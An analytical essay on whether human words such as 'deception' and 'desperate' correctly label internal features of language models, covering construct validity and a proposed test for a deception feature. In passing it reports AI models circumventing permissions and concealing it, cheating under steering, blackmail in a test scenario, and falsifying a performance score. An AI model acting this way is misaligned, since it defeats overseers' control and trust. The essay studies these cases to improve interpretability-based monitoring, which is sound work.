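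SAE features do not support the idea of one direction per emotion word. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) looked for features that affect which emotion a model attributes to someone in a text. It found about 251 in each model, or 3.3 per emotion in each layer, and the pattern differed between emotions. It also separated features specific to particular emotions from less selective ones. A single "sad" vector might therefore combine several components, some of which also contribute to "afraid". The number of components may partly reflect the size of the SAE's dictionary. The study concerns how models recognize emotions, so it cannot show which components would drive blackmail.

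Researchers can also start from the causes of an emotion. Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, broke jealousy down into two causes that psychologists consider central: someone else does better, and the contest matters to one's self-image. They computed a direction for each cause from 200 pairs of short scenarios that differed only in that cause, and used the day of the week as an irrelevant control. In eight models, the two causes together accounted for much of how the models judged jealousy, and steering with the directions changed those judgements. This suggests that researchers could have found usable directions from a list of causes as well as from a list of emotions, so the success of the 171 words doesn't show that they are the model's own categories.

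A forum essay, *When Emotion Descriptors Fail*, goes further and calls for new names for functions that people do not share. It suggests that some emotion vectors help a model manage conflicting constraints on what it may write. This is speculation, but the tools that Anthropic applied to Mythos Preview already give different descriptions of the same kind of conduct. The SAE features active while the model built a workaround to get past its permissions and then concealed it had names such as "strategic manipulation". A tool that turns activations into English described "escalating excitement" during the building and a cleanup to avoid detection afterwards. A list of emotions includes a word for the excitement but no equally direct word for the cleanup.

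A fairer comparison of the lists would need new stories, some with characters who stay calm in hopeless situations and others with characters who become frantic over minor problems. Researchers could compute a vector from each set and steer the model with each vector in the blackmail scenario. If only the vector from the calm characters raised the blackmail rate, "running out of options" would be a better label than "desperate".

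## Do the objections from neuroscience apply to language models?

"Running out of options" might describe one of Claude's vectors better than "desperate", much as "constructing a scene" might describe what the hippocampus does better than "memory". But everyday words could fit a language model better than they fit a brain. The model learned from human writing, researchers can read and change all of its activations, and any good learner may end up with certain concepts.

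### Learning from human text

Keeping track of who is lying to whom helps a model predict the next line of a crime novel. Training on human writing therefore favors learning the concept of lying, whereas no evolutionary pressure organized the brain by English words. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) points out that models develop representations that often correspond to human conceptual categories, without anyone programming them in.

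This is a good reason to expect features for the concepts people write about, but it doesn't show that those concepts organize the model's own processing. A model also needs a concept of seasickness to predict what sailors write, and that is no reason to think anything in the model works like seasickness. A comment on the forum essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* makes a similar distinction about people, who have concepts of egoism and altruism but whose instincts make them neither wholly egoistic nor wholly altruistic.

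The reply is less convincing for a chatbot, which writes by continuing a text where an assistant is speaking. It may use what it has learned about people to predict what the assistant would do next. In Claude, the same emotion vectors applied to both human and AI speakers, and strengthening the "desperate" vector made the assistant cheat. A concept learned for describing people can therefore shape the model's own behavior, but researchers have to check this for each concept. For example, Gemma's feature for "deception and manipulation" was inactive during most of its lies.

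Similar behaviour in models and people doesn't settle the question either. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a reasoning test in which people choose the missing shape in a grid. When other researchers replaced the shapes with digits standing for properties such as size and colour, language models did about as well as people. But the models may have used a different algorithm from the one people use.

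### Full access to the network

Neuroscientists can record only some of a brain's neurons, and fMRI averages over a great many of them. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the advantages of studying artificial networks, the first being that researchers can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like. They can also change any activation and run the same input again. Some of the confusion about fear and the amygdala came from coarse measurements, and that part should not carry over to models.

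Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how much researchers can learn from such access. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer, based on a complete map of its 3,510 transistors and their connections. The simulation gave the state of every transistor at every moment while the chip started up one of three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. They then studied the chip using methods that neuroscientists use to study brains.

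First they damaged the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. The damage made no difference for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. For another 186, it stopped only one game, so a neuroscientist might have labeled some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". But these transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that only one of the games needed.

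Jonas and Kording next looked at what each transistor responded to. A few switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although the five they examined had no direct role in setting it. They think activity and brightness were probably related because both changed between stages of the game. Average activity in different areas of the chip also showed rhythms much like those in brains, but they were by-products of the computation. A statistical test of which areas influence each other found some real connections but missed an obvious one.

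Finally, they broke down the activity of all the transistors into six components, a number they chose by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. They compared the components with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some matched the chip's clock, and another matched the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. These matches were real, but they didn't show what an engineering student learns about the chip: it fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next.

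Interpretability researchers use similar methods. Ablating a feature resembles damaging a transistor, and a label based on a feature's top examples resembles the finding about brightness. The six components are similar to SAE features because both are learned patterns that are added together, in amounts that are never negative, to reconstruct activity. A component that matches the clock would get an excellent label score.

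However, Jonas and Kording deliberately worked under some of a biologist's limitations. They ran only commercial games, and they say the damage experiments would have been far more meaningful if they had controlled exactly which code the chip was running. Interpretability researchers can do something similar by writing prompts that differ in a single detail, such as the dose of Tylenol. Jonas and Kording also say that a better theory would have helped, because someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for one. Full access makes any hypothesis much easier to test, although, as Poeppel and Adolfi argued, it doesn't supply the right one. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes testing neuroscience's methods on artificial networks, which are more like brains than a processor is.

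### Do good learners find the same concepts?

If the world itself favours certain concepts, people and models might both learn them. This is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed. An abstraction here is a short summary that keeps the information that is useful for prediction, as temperature does for a gas.

*Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which two learners' summaries are guaranteed to translate into each other. Suppose someone flips a biased coin 2,000 times. Once you know the bias, the first thousand flips don't help you predict the second thousand. You can also estimate the bias well from either half alone. A summary that meets both conditions, at least approximately, is called a natural latent, and two learners who each find one have found essentially the same thing, even if they model the coin differently. The forum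 essay *an ontology of representations limits of universality* accepts the mathematics but doubts that the important concepts generally meet the conditions. "Deception" might not, because one lie may tell you little about the next, and it is unclear what summary would make them independent.

The best-known evidence for convergence comes from Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that as networks become more capable, their representations approach a shared statistical model of reality. To compare a vision model with a language model, they took 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten others that the vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten that the language model did. If $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are these two sets of neighbours for pair $i$, the models' agreement is

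$$\frac{1}{1024}\sum_{i=1}^{1024}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{10}$$

Random neighbours would give a score of about 0.01, and identical neighbours a score of 1. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, reaching 0.16. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones were also more alike. Huh and colleagues suggest that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, that larger models are better at finding the best representation, and that networks tend towards simple solutions. They leave open whether 0.16 is high or low, and acknowledge that models may be converging partly because developers want them to resemble people.

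Researchers have since disputed how much the models share. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger models can score higher by chance, because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by using shuffled data to estimate the scores expected by chance. After the correction, measures that compare all the distances at once mostly stopped rising with model size, but agreement about neighbours remained.

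In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) looked for neighbours among 15 million samples instead of 1,024, and agreement fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With so many images available, a vision model might match a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, agreement stayed stable. They conclude that the models share broad categories but organize the details differently.

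Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that these studies conflict largely because their tests differ in strictness. The ten nearest neighbours out of 15 million are much closer than the ten nearest out of 1,024, which explains at least part of the fall. They also found that the correction for luck can remove a trend. In one family of models, it changed the correlation between model size and agreement from 0.68 to −0.85. They consider it an open question whether models are converging on the same overall structure. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the Platonic hypothesis until its supporters say which differences between representations they would ignore.

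Agreement on broad categories is weak support for labels such as "deception", which depend on fine distinctions, such as that between a lie and a joke. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) may be more relevant. It found that independently trained models share directions *between* samples even when the samples' positions differ. Concept vectors are directions of this sort, so some of them might carry over from one model to another. But this would not show that the models use them in the same way. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that they were much more similar in how they represented their input than in the processing that led to an answer. Untrained models were more alike than trained ones, with similarity scores of 0.864 and 0.612 respectively, so some of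 the similarity comes from their shared design.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* offers a more modest explanation, by analogy with evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both have to swim fast, but squid also swim fast with a very different body. Learners may likewise arrive at similar concepts when they have similar data, tasks and designs, and at different ones when these change. An image classifier and a person both recognize a picture of an apple, but a tiny, carefully chosen change to the pixels can make the classifier label it a toaster, while the person hardly notices a difference. Classifiers trained to give consistent answers at several resolutions make more humanlike mistakes, so a change in design brought their concepts closer to ours.

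This seems to fit the evidence best. Language models train on what people wrote about things they noticed, so we would expect the models to share many of our concepts. But a model's concept of deception could match ours on ordinary text and differ in unusual cases, as happened with the apple.

### Why the problem may be worse in models

Neuroscientists can use shared ancestry to interpret a brain. People and rats inherited many of the same structures, so neuroscientists may learn something about human fear from experiments on threatened rats. Fear also has an obvious use for an animal with a body to protect. A language model has no such history, so researchers have no comparable clue to what a "fear" vector would be for.

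Koepke and colleagues recall the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each animal lives in its own perceptual world, a tick's made up largely of warmth and a bat's of echoes. They also cite the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a lion even if it could talk. These comparisons with animals exaggerate the problem for language models, which learned language from human writing. Our words probably describe a model's concepts of chairs and weddings better than its responses to things people never encounter, such as a shrinking token budget.

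Neuroscientists can also ask people what they were feeling or trying to do. Their answers can be wrong, but a model's reports about itself are even harder to use as a check, because the model learned to describe minds from people's descriptions of their own. Shah and colleagues note that the reasoning a model writes out can omit what determined its answer.

Another difficulty is that language models write most of the labels. In *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke explains why a clever interpreter can be less trustworthy than a simple one. He can't read German well enough to recognize verbs, but a mind reader who knew German could combine his brain's responses to various letter combinations into a pattern that was active whenever he saw a German verb. The knowledge of German would belong to the mind reader. Similarly, a very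 large probe might find a pattern for beliefs about other people's beliefs in a tiny model that cannot reason about such beliefs.

Researchers keep probes simple for this reason, but the models that label features are complex. A labelling model with a concept of deception can recognize it in a feature's top examples even if the feature responds only to a few words that liars in fiction tend to use. The labelling model has also learned from similar text to the model it describes, so it is likely to use human concepts in its labels whether or not the other model uses them. Neuroscientists publicly debate what to call a brain area, but nobody reads most of the labels in a dictionary with millions of features.

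### What to do with labels that fit badly

Each proposal for handling mental categories that don't fit the brain has a counterpart for language models. Researchers could *refine* a label, replacing "deception" with something like "withholding a known answer". This should be easier than in neuroscience, because they can test the new label on the same model within hours. But the new label can also be too broad, as Klein warned. "Managing information" would cover every case of deception, along with nearly everything else a language model does.

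They could also replace human categories with ones derived from the network. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) does this in part, using cognitive neuroscience's methods for mapping a brain without assuming that the model's mechanisms are the same as the brain's. New categories might describe the network more accurately, but they would be harder to use. A safety team knows why it should worry about deception, but it would need much more research to know whether to worry about a category with no familiar name.

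Goedecke defends a third option, which is to keep using everyday words for a model's behaviour whatever its features turn out to be. He thinks people were right to find OpenAI's GPT-4o more obsequious than its o3, although nobody knows which patterns of activity "obsequious" corresponds to, in models or in people. He draws on Dennett's essay on real patterns, which compares several views of belief, from the view that beliefs are identifiable parts of the brain to the view that beliefs don't exist. Goedecke points out that one could take any of these views about concepts in a language model, and that the difficulty of choosing between them has never stopped anyone from studying people.

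This is a good defence of calling a model obsequious. It also lets us say that a model deceived someone even if every feature labelled "deception" was inactive. But everyday words are useful partly because human traits tend to last and to show up together, and models' traits may not. Claude's "desperate" vector, for example, doesn't track a lasting mood. Safety researchers most want features to reveal what a model might do before it does it, and words for behaviour can't do that. The released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized the blackmail scenario as a test, so its good behaviour there didn't show what it would do in a real case.

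Using *several vocabularies* avoids some of these problems, because labels that describe different things can all be correct. For the feature that was active while Claude Mythos Preview searched for credentials, "risky code" describes the topic, "caution" describes the effect of strengthening the feature, and "reckless" describes what the model did without steering.

### Is there a short explanation to find?

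Some sceptics think better labels would not solve the problem. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, note that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation people can understand might need to fit into a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is a reduction of at least a billion to one. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. They see no reason to assume that a model reasons by steps a person could follow. A driver often can't explain why they chose one parking space over the next, because too many small influences played a part.

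This counts against a short explanation of a whole model, but a label only has to describe one feature. "Adds modulo 59" is a short and accurate description of what a network does, however many numbers the network contains. Hendrycks and Hiscott also judged that interpretability had produced almost no returns, but they wrote before Anthropic used labelled features to monitor Claude Mythos Preview. They would rather study patterns across many neurons, using concept vectors, which are directions for concepts such as honesty. Researchers would still have to find out whether "honesty" is the right name for such a direction. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies to sceptics in general that it is reasonable to doubt a particular new theory, but a poor bet that every theory will fail.

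Their point about exceptions is harder to answer. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and a short description is likely to leave those out. The label "deception" could describe a feature accurately for thousands of ordinary lies but fail for the rare kind that a safety team is looking for.

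## What evidence would justify a label?

Researchers can't check a label such as "deception" by looking up what the feature means. Psychologists have the same problem with tests of traits such as anxiety. No single behaviour is the true measure of anxiety, so they have no correct scores against which to validate a questionnaire.

### Construct validity

In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a way to check whether a psychological test measures the property it is named after. A theory of anxiety, for example, connects anxiety with other things, so scores on an anxiety questionnaire should be higher just before an exam than a week later, higher in people who have panic attacks, and lower after a sedative. Cronbach and Meehl called such a set of connections a nomological network. The more of these predictions hold, the better the questionnaire's construct validity, the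 degree to which it measures anxiety. When a prediction fails, the questionnaire may be measuring something else, but the theory may also be wrong, or the experiment badly designed.

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added two requirements in 1959. Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring the same thing agree, as when a questionnaire and a clinician's interview identify the same people as anxious. Discriminant validity means that the measure doesn't respond to related but different things. A heart-rate monitor would agree with the questionnaire before an exam, but it would fail this second requirement because it would also respond to climbing stairs.

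Tests on near neighbours can be much more informative than further positive examples. Suppose that a feature responds either to deception or to withholding information of any kind. On both labels, we might expect it to fire on 90% of lies, so seeing it fire on one more lie favours neither. Now take an open refusal, such as declining to reveal a password. We might expect the feature to fire on 5% of these if "deception" is right and 90% if "withholding information" is. A single refusal on which it stays silent then favours "deception" by a factor of

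$$\frac{1-0.05}{1-0.90} = 9.5$$

### What the frameworks ask for

The Mechanistic Validity project adapts standards of this kind to interpretability. Its *Case Study* rates SAE features against 27 criteria from philosophy of science, neuroscience, pharmacology, measurement theory and interpretability. It rates features as a class "weak" in all five areas. They clearly pass only one criterion, which requires researchers to state what level of description they mean.

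*Case Study* also sets out a few linked predictions for a typical feature. It should fire on text that matches its label but not on related text that doesn't. Steering it should change the output, its direction should favour relevant tokens, and it should reappear when the dictionary is retrained with another seed. It should have one role, rather than several that happen to occur together. Researchers have mostly tested whether features fire on matching text, a test the project calls circular because the label came from the same examples.

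This is too harsh on labels that also fit passages the labelling model never saw, since they have passed a real test, though an easy one. Some of the gaps are also smaller than the ratings suggest. For example, Gerasimov and colleagues compared features across 96 training runs, and *AxBench* compared features with probes. An unstable feature may also be one of several good descriptions of the same subspace, although the project holds that a result that doesn't recur can't be valid. But the low rating mainly reflects missing evidence, and the project accepts that many features may be real.

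Joshi and colleagues focus on whether a claim goes further than its evidence. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, with refusals as their example. If a feature is more active when a model refuses, researchers can say that refusal is *decodable* from it. If changing the feature changes how often the model refuses, they can say that it *affects* refusal under the conditions they tested. The top of the ladder consists of counterfactual claims about single cases, such as the claim that the model would have refused a particular harmful request if the feature had been stronger.

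To test a counterfactual claim about a language model, researchers can rerun a prompt with one activation changed, but they have to decide what else to hold fixed. If later layers compensate for a missing feature, the answer to "would the model have lied without it?" depends on whether the experiment allows that compensation. Joshi and colleagues admit that counterfactual guarantees are exceptionally difficult to obtain, so if every label required one, almost no labels would be justified.

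They also set a strict standard for evidence from steering, because a direction that makes a model more honest may mix several concepts. Before saying that the model represents honesty, they would want the direction to work on new kinds of text, have few side effects and combine predictably with other interventions.

In 2024 Martina Vilas and colleagues proposed a general framework for interpretability based on lessons from cognitive neuroscience. Hu and colleagues turn such lessons into five principles, several of which concern what a component does and how it works with others. They also ask whether the model uses the information that researchers can read from a component. In human vision, for example, researchers can decode an object's category from many brain areas, but activity in only some of those areas predicts how people will categorize the object.

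Another of their principles is to treat the choice of object as a hypothesis. SAE researchers tend to assume that what they are looking for is a feature, when it could be a group of features or a sequence of steps. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers can still decode information about a task from a population of neurons after excluding every neuron that responds selectively to it. Joshi and colleagues' ladder would not catch a mistaken choice of object, because even careful claims can be about the wrong one. Hu and colleagues do not specify how much evidence is enough.

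### A protocol for a "deception" feature

A test of one candidate feature can combine these demands. The first step is to choose the feature using one set of examples and test it on another. Suppose that a dictionary has 131,072 features, each of which fires at random on half of all responses. With eight lies and eight honest responses, the chance that a given feature fires on every lie and no honest response is 1 in 2¹⁶, or 1 in 65,536. On average, two features would separate the sixteen responses perfectly by chance. Neuroscientists face the same problem. In a 2009 demonstration, a brain scan of a dead salmon showed "active" tissue until the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

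Before collecting the test examples, the researchers write down what they expect. They also choose the most plausible rival labels, preferably with help from someone who doubts that the feature tracks deception. Here the rivals are "text about deception" and "withholding information":

| What the model does | Text about deception | Withholding information | The model is deceiving |
|---|---|---|---|
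| Hides a product's fault from a customer without instructions to do so | Quiet | Active | Active |
| Lies to a customer because its instructions say to | Active | Active | Active |
| Writes a story about a con artist | Active | Quiet | Quiet |
| Repeats a misconception it has learned | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet |
| Openly declines to reveal a password | Quiet | Active | Quiet |

Instructed lies can't distinguish between these labels, because the feature should be active whichever label is right. If the feature is also active when the model lies without being told to, it isn't responding only to the topic. Open refusals help distinguish deceiving from withholding, because the model withholds information without deceiving anyone. Several probes failed to distinguish lying from disobedience, so the tests should also include some lies that follow instructions and some honest answers that violate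 them.

The researchers distinguish lies from honest mistakes by comparing the model's answers with those it gives in a neutral setting, as von Klinski and colleagues did. They also vary what the customer knows. A false statement about the product can't fool a customer who has already read the fault report, so a feature that tracks attempts to create a false belief should become less active when the model is told that the customer has read it.

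The number of honest examples also matters. With the rates in the earlier example, most alarms are false once the feature fires on more than about 0.9% of honest responses. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is no higher than this, the researchers would need about 330 honest responses with no false alarms, because 0.991³³⁰ is about 0.05. These honest responses should resemble the ones on which people will use the feature.

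The researchers then change the feature's strength, staying within the range it reaches without intervention. When the model lied, they lower the feature to its usual level in matching honest responses, and when it was honest, they raise the feature to its usual level in lies. For comparison, they make equally large changes to randomly chosen features. They also check whether the model still writes fiction, keeps passwords secret and answers factual questions as well as before. If lowering the feature reduces lying but also makes the model reveal passwords, "withholding information" becomes the better label.

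Finally, they repeat the test with a probe and with another dictionary, preferably a different type of SAE trained on different text. They check whether a feature chosen from the second dictionary in the same way shows the same pattern across the five cases. Its direction need not be identical to the first feature's.

### Which result would support which claim?

The results bear differently on the four things a "deception" label can mean:

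1. *The feature fires on text about deception.* It should fire on new stories and news reports about deception and stay quiet on similar ones about honest people, such as a crime novel's truthful witness. This requires no interventions.
2. *The feature represents the concept of deception.* It should also respond to unfamiliar kinds of deception and to other languages. Lowering it should make the model worse at saying which character is lying, but not at saying which character is tall.
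3. *The model uses the feature as the concept implies.* Changes at normal strength should make the model lie more or less often, with much smaller effects on fiction and open refusals.
4. *The model is deceiving someone when the feature is active.* Without any steering, the feature should match the last column of the table, depend on what the listener knows and rarely give false alarms.

A feature could pass the fourth test and fail the third, like a warning light that reliably indicates a fault without causing it. Such a feature would be enough for monitoring, but turning it down would not make the model honest. A feature that passes only the first test could still help someone search a large collection of transcripts for discussions of fraud.

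Failed tests also need careful interpretation. If lowering the feature has no effect on lying, the model may have compensated for the change. If no feature in either dictionary passes the fourth test, the model may still have an internal state, spread over many features, that distinguishes its deceptions.

### A label that came with predictions

The most thorough recent attempt to justify a psychological label concerns a group of directions rather than a single feature. It draws on global workspace theory, which holds that the brain has many specialized processors working in parallel, mostly unconsciously. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to the other processors. The theory specifies properties that accessible information should have, so a claim to have found a workspace can be tested by checking for them.

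Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for one in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started with one property, that people can report what is in the workspace, and searched for directions that dispose the model to say particular words. Let $\mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}$ be the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. They calculated how a small change to it affects the final layer at the same token or a later one, $t'$, and averaged this over a thousand prompts:

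$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial\,\mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial\,\mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

A table of such rates of change is called a Jacobian. Combining it with the matrix that turns final activations into scores for each token gives one direction per token in the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues call what these directions can express, a few at a time, the J-space. They then tested five predictions about its function and three about its structure:

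| Prediction | Main result |
|---|---|
| The model can report its contents | Swapping the J-space part of a concept put the new concept among the five likeliest answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest of the concept |
| The model can control them on request | "Orange" appeared while the model copied a sentence about a painting, if its instructions were to concentrate on citrus fruits |
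| They take part in reasoning | Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed an answer about legs from 8 to 6, and such swaps worked on 70% of two-step questions |
| Many tasks can use the same content | Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, language and continent, but swaps of this kind worked in only 76 of 192 trials |
| Automatic processing does not need them | After a swap from Spanish to French, the model named the language as French but went on writing Spanish |
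| Only some layers have a workspace | Its contents were coherent from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network |
| Its capacity is limited | About 25 directions were active at once, with less than 10% of the variance |
| It broadcasts widely | Later components amplified its directions up to about ten times as much as random ones |

The result on reporting proves little by itself, because Gurnee and colleagues chose the directions for their effect on the model's output. The other functional predictions could more easily have failed. The study also tests discriminant validity by comparing the J-space with the rest of the model's activity. For the two-step questions, the researchers used a different method to find directions for the unspoken concepts, then split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61% of trials,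 compared with 28% for the outside part. The rate for the outside part fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

Swaps of the unspoken concept had to take place earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, by about 17% of its depth. This suggests that the model works out the concept first and uses it to find the answer. It also counts against a rival explanation of the "spider" result, that the direction for "spider" already contains some "8" and swapping it just swaps the answer indirectly.

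Some of the tests came from outside the team. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, commented on drafts of the study. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments that followed. In one, a passage hinted at France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and the model had to name either that country or a different one. Removing "France" from the early layers of the J-space hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but it failed to avoid the word about five times as often. Human tests of conscious control use the same contrast. A prediction proposed by someone else is harder to fit to results the researchers already have, so this test is stronger evidence than another one they chose themselves.

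### What the workspace label leaves open

The prediction about automatic processing is less secure than the Spanish example makes it seem. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the most active J-space directions, the model did as well as before on multiple-choice exam questions but much worse at translation and summaries. Few people would have guessed that answering exam questions is the automatic task. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that independence from the J-space could define automatic processing in a language model. But the prediction would then be true by definition, so it would no longer support the label. Researchers would need a separate measure of which tasks are automatic, such as how much practice the model had at them in training.

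Several other labels also fit most of the results. In the commentaries, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors distinguish a privileged *set* of representations that the model can report and reason with, a unified *stream* of them, and a workspace in the theory's full sense. They find strong evidence for the set and suggestive evidence for the stream. A full workspace would also need separate specialized modules to broadcast to, and the researchers don't claim to have found any. Even the wide broadcasting might result partly from the method, which is designed to find directions with large effects on later output.

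Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research on language models at Google DeepMind, prefers the terms "cognitive space" or "working memory". He is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in such a space, but has no strong view on whether it resembles a global workspace. His team repeated some of the experiments on Alibaba's smaller Qwen 3.6 27B. Swaps changed the model's reports only weakly, and the model had moderate success at holding a concept in mind. On two-step questions, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the unspoken concept, as the rival explanation of the "spider" result would predict. Tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because the model was weaker or the team made mistakes.

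Capacity is also uncertain. The 25 directions may include several words for one idea, and when the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time. Dehaene and Naccache also expected "ignition", a sudden all-or-none entry into the workspace. When Gurnee and colleagues fed the model a blend of two country names, early layers reflected the blend, while later layers settled sharply on one country. Dehaene and Naccache found this encouraging but did not consider ignition fully demonstrated.

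The words that appear in the J-space are also labels. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a model that falsified a performance score. "Manipulation" appeared as the model typed the false numbers. "Realistic" appeared as it decided to make the edit, and Anthropic reads this as a likely sign that the model wanted the data to look plausible. The method shows that the model was disposed to say these words. A model might have the same disposition if it recognized its conduct as manipulative or expected a reviewer to call it that. Researchers would need controls like those in the deception protocol to tell recognition from intention.

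### More modest names

The name "J-space" is neutral because it refers to the Jacobian. Someone who rejects the comparison with a global workspace can still use the term and repeat the experiments. A bare number such as "feature 14971" is even more neutral, but people can't search for it unless they already know it. People who work with the feature every day will also soon give it a nickname, perhaps a less careful one than a labelling model would produce.

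Researchers can also state the scope of a label. "Active on English stories about betrayal; effect on behaviour unknown" is harder to misread than "deception", but it is too long for most charts, and readers are likely to shorten it when they repeat it. A list of features could show the short label and keep the full description one click away, though most people would then see only the short label.

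Researchers can also choose verbs that match their evidence, writing that a feature "predicts" lying or "changes the rate of" lying instead of "encodes" it. These verbs are easy to adopt, but they make results sound less exciting. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. That count depends on their judgment of how strong each verb was, and some researchers may use "encodes" by convention without meaning anything causal.

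A label could also come with a grade for its evidence. *Case Study* uses "proposed" for features that have only a label and "causally suggestive" for those with some support from interventions. Researchers could grade every new feature "proposed" and run the full protocol only on features that someone plans to act on. Nearly all the features in a dictionary of 34 million would then stay at "proposed", including any that respond to a kind of misconduct nobody has thought to test for.
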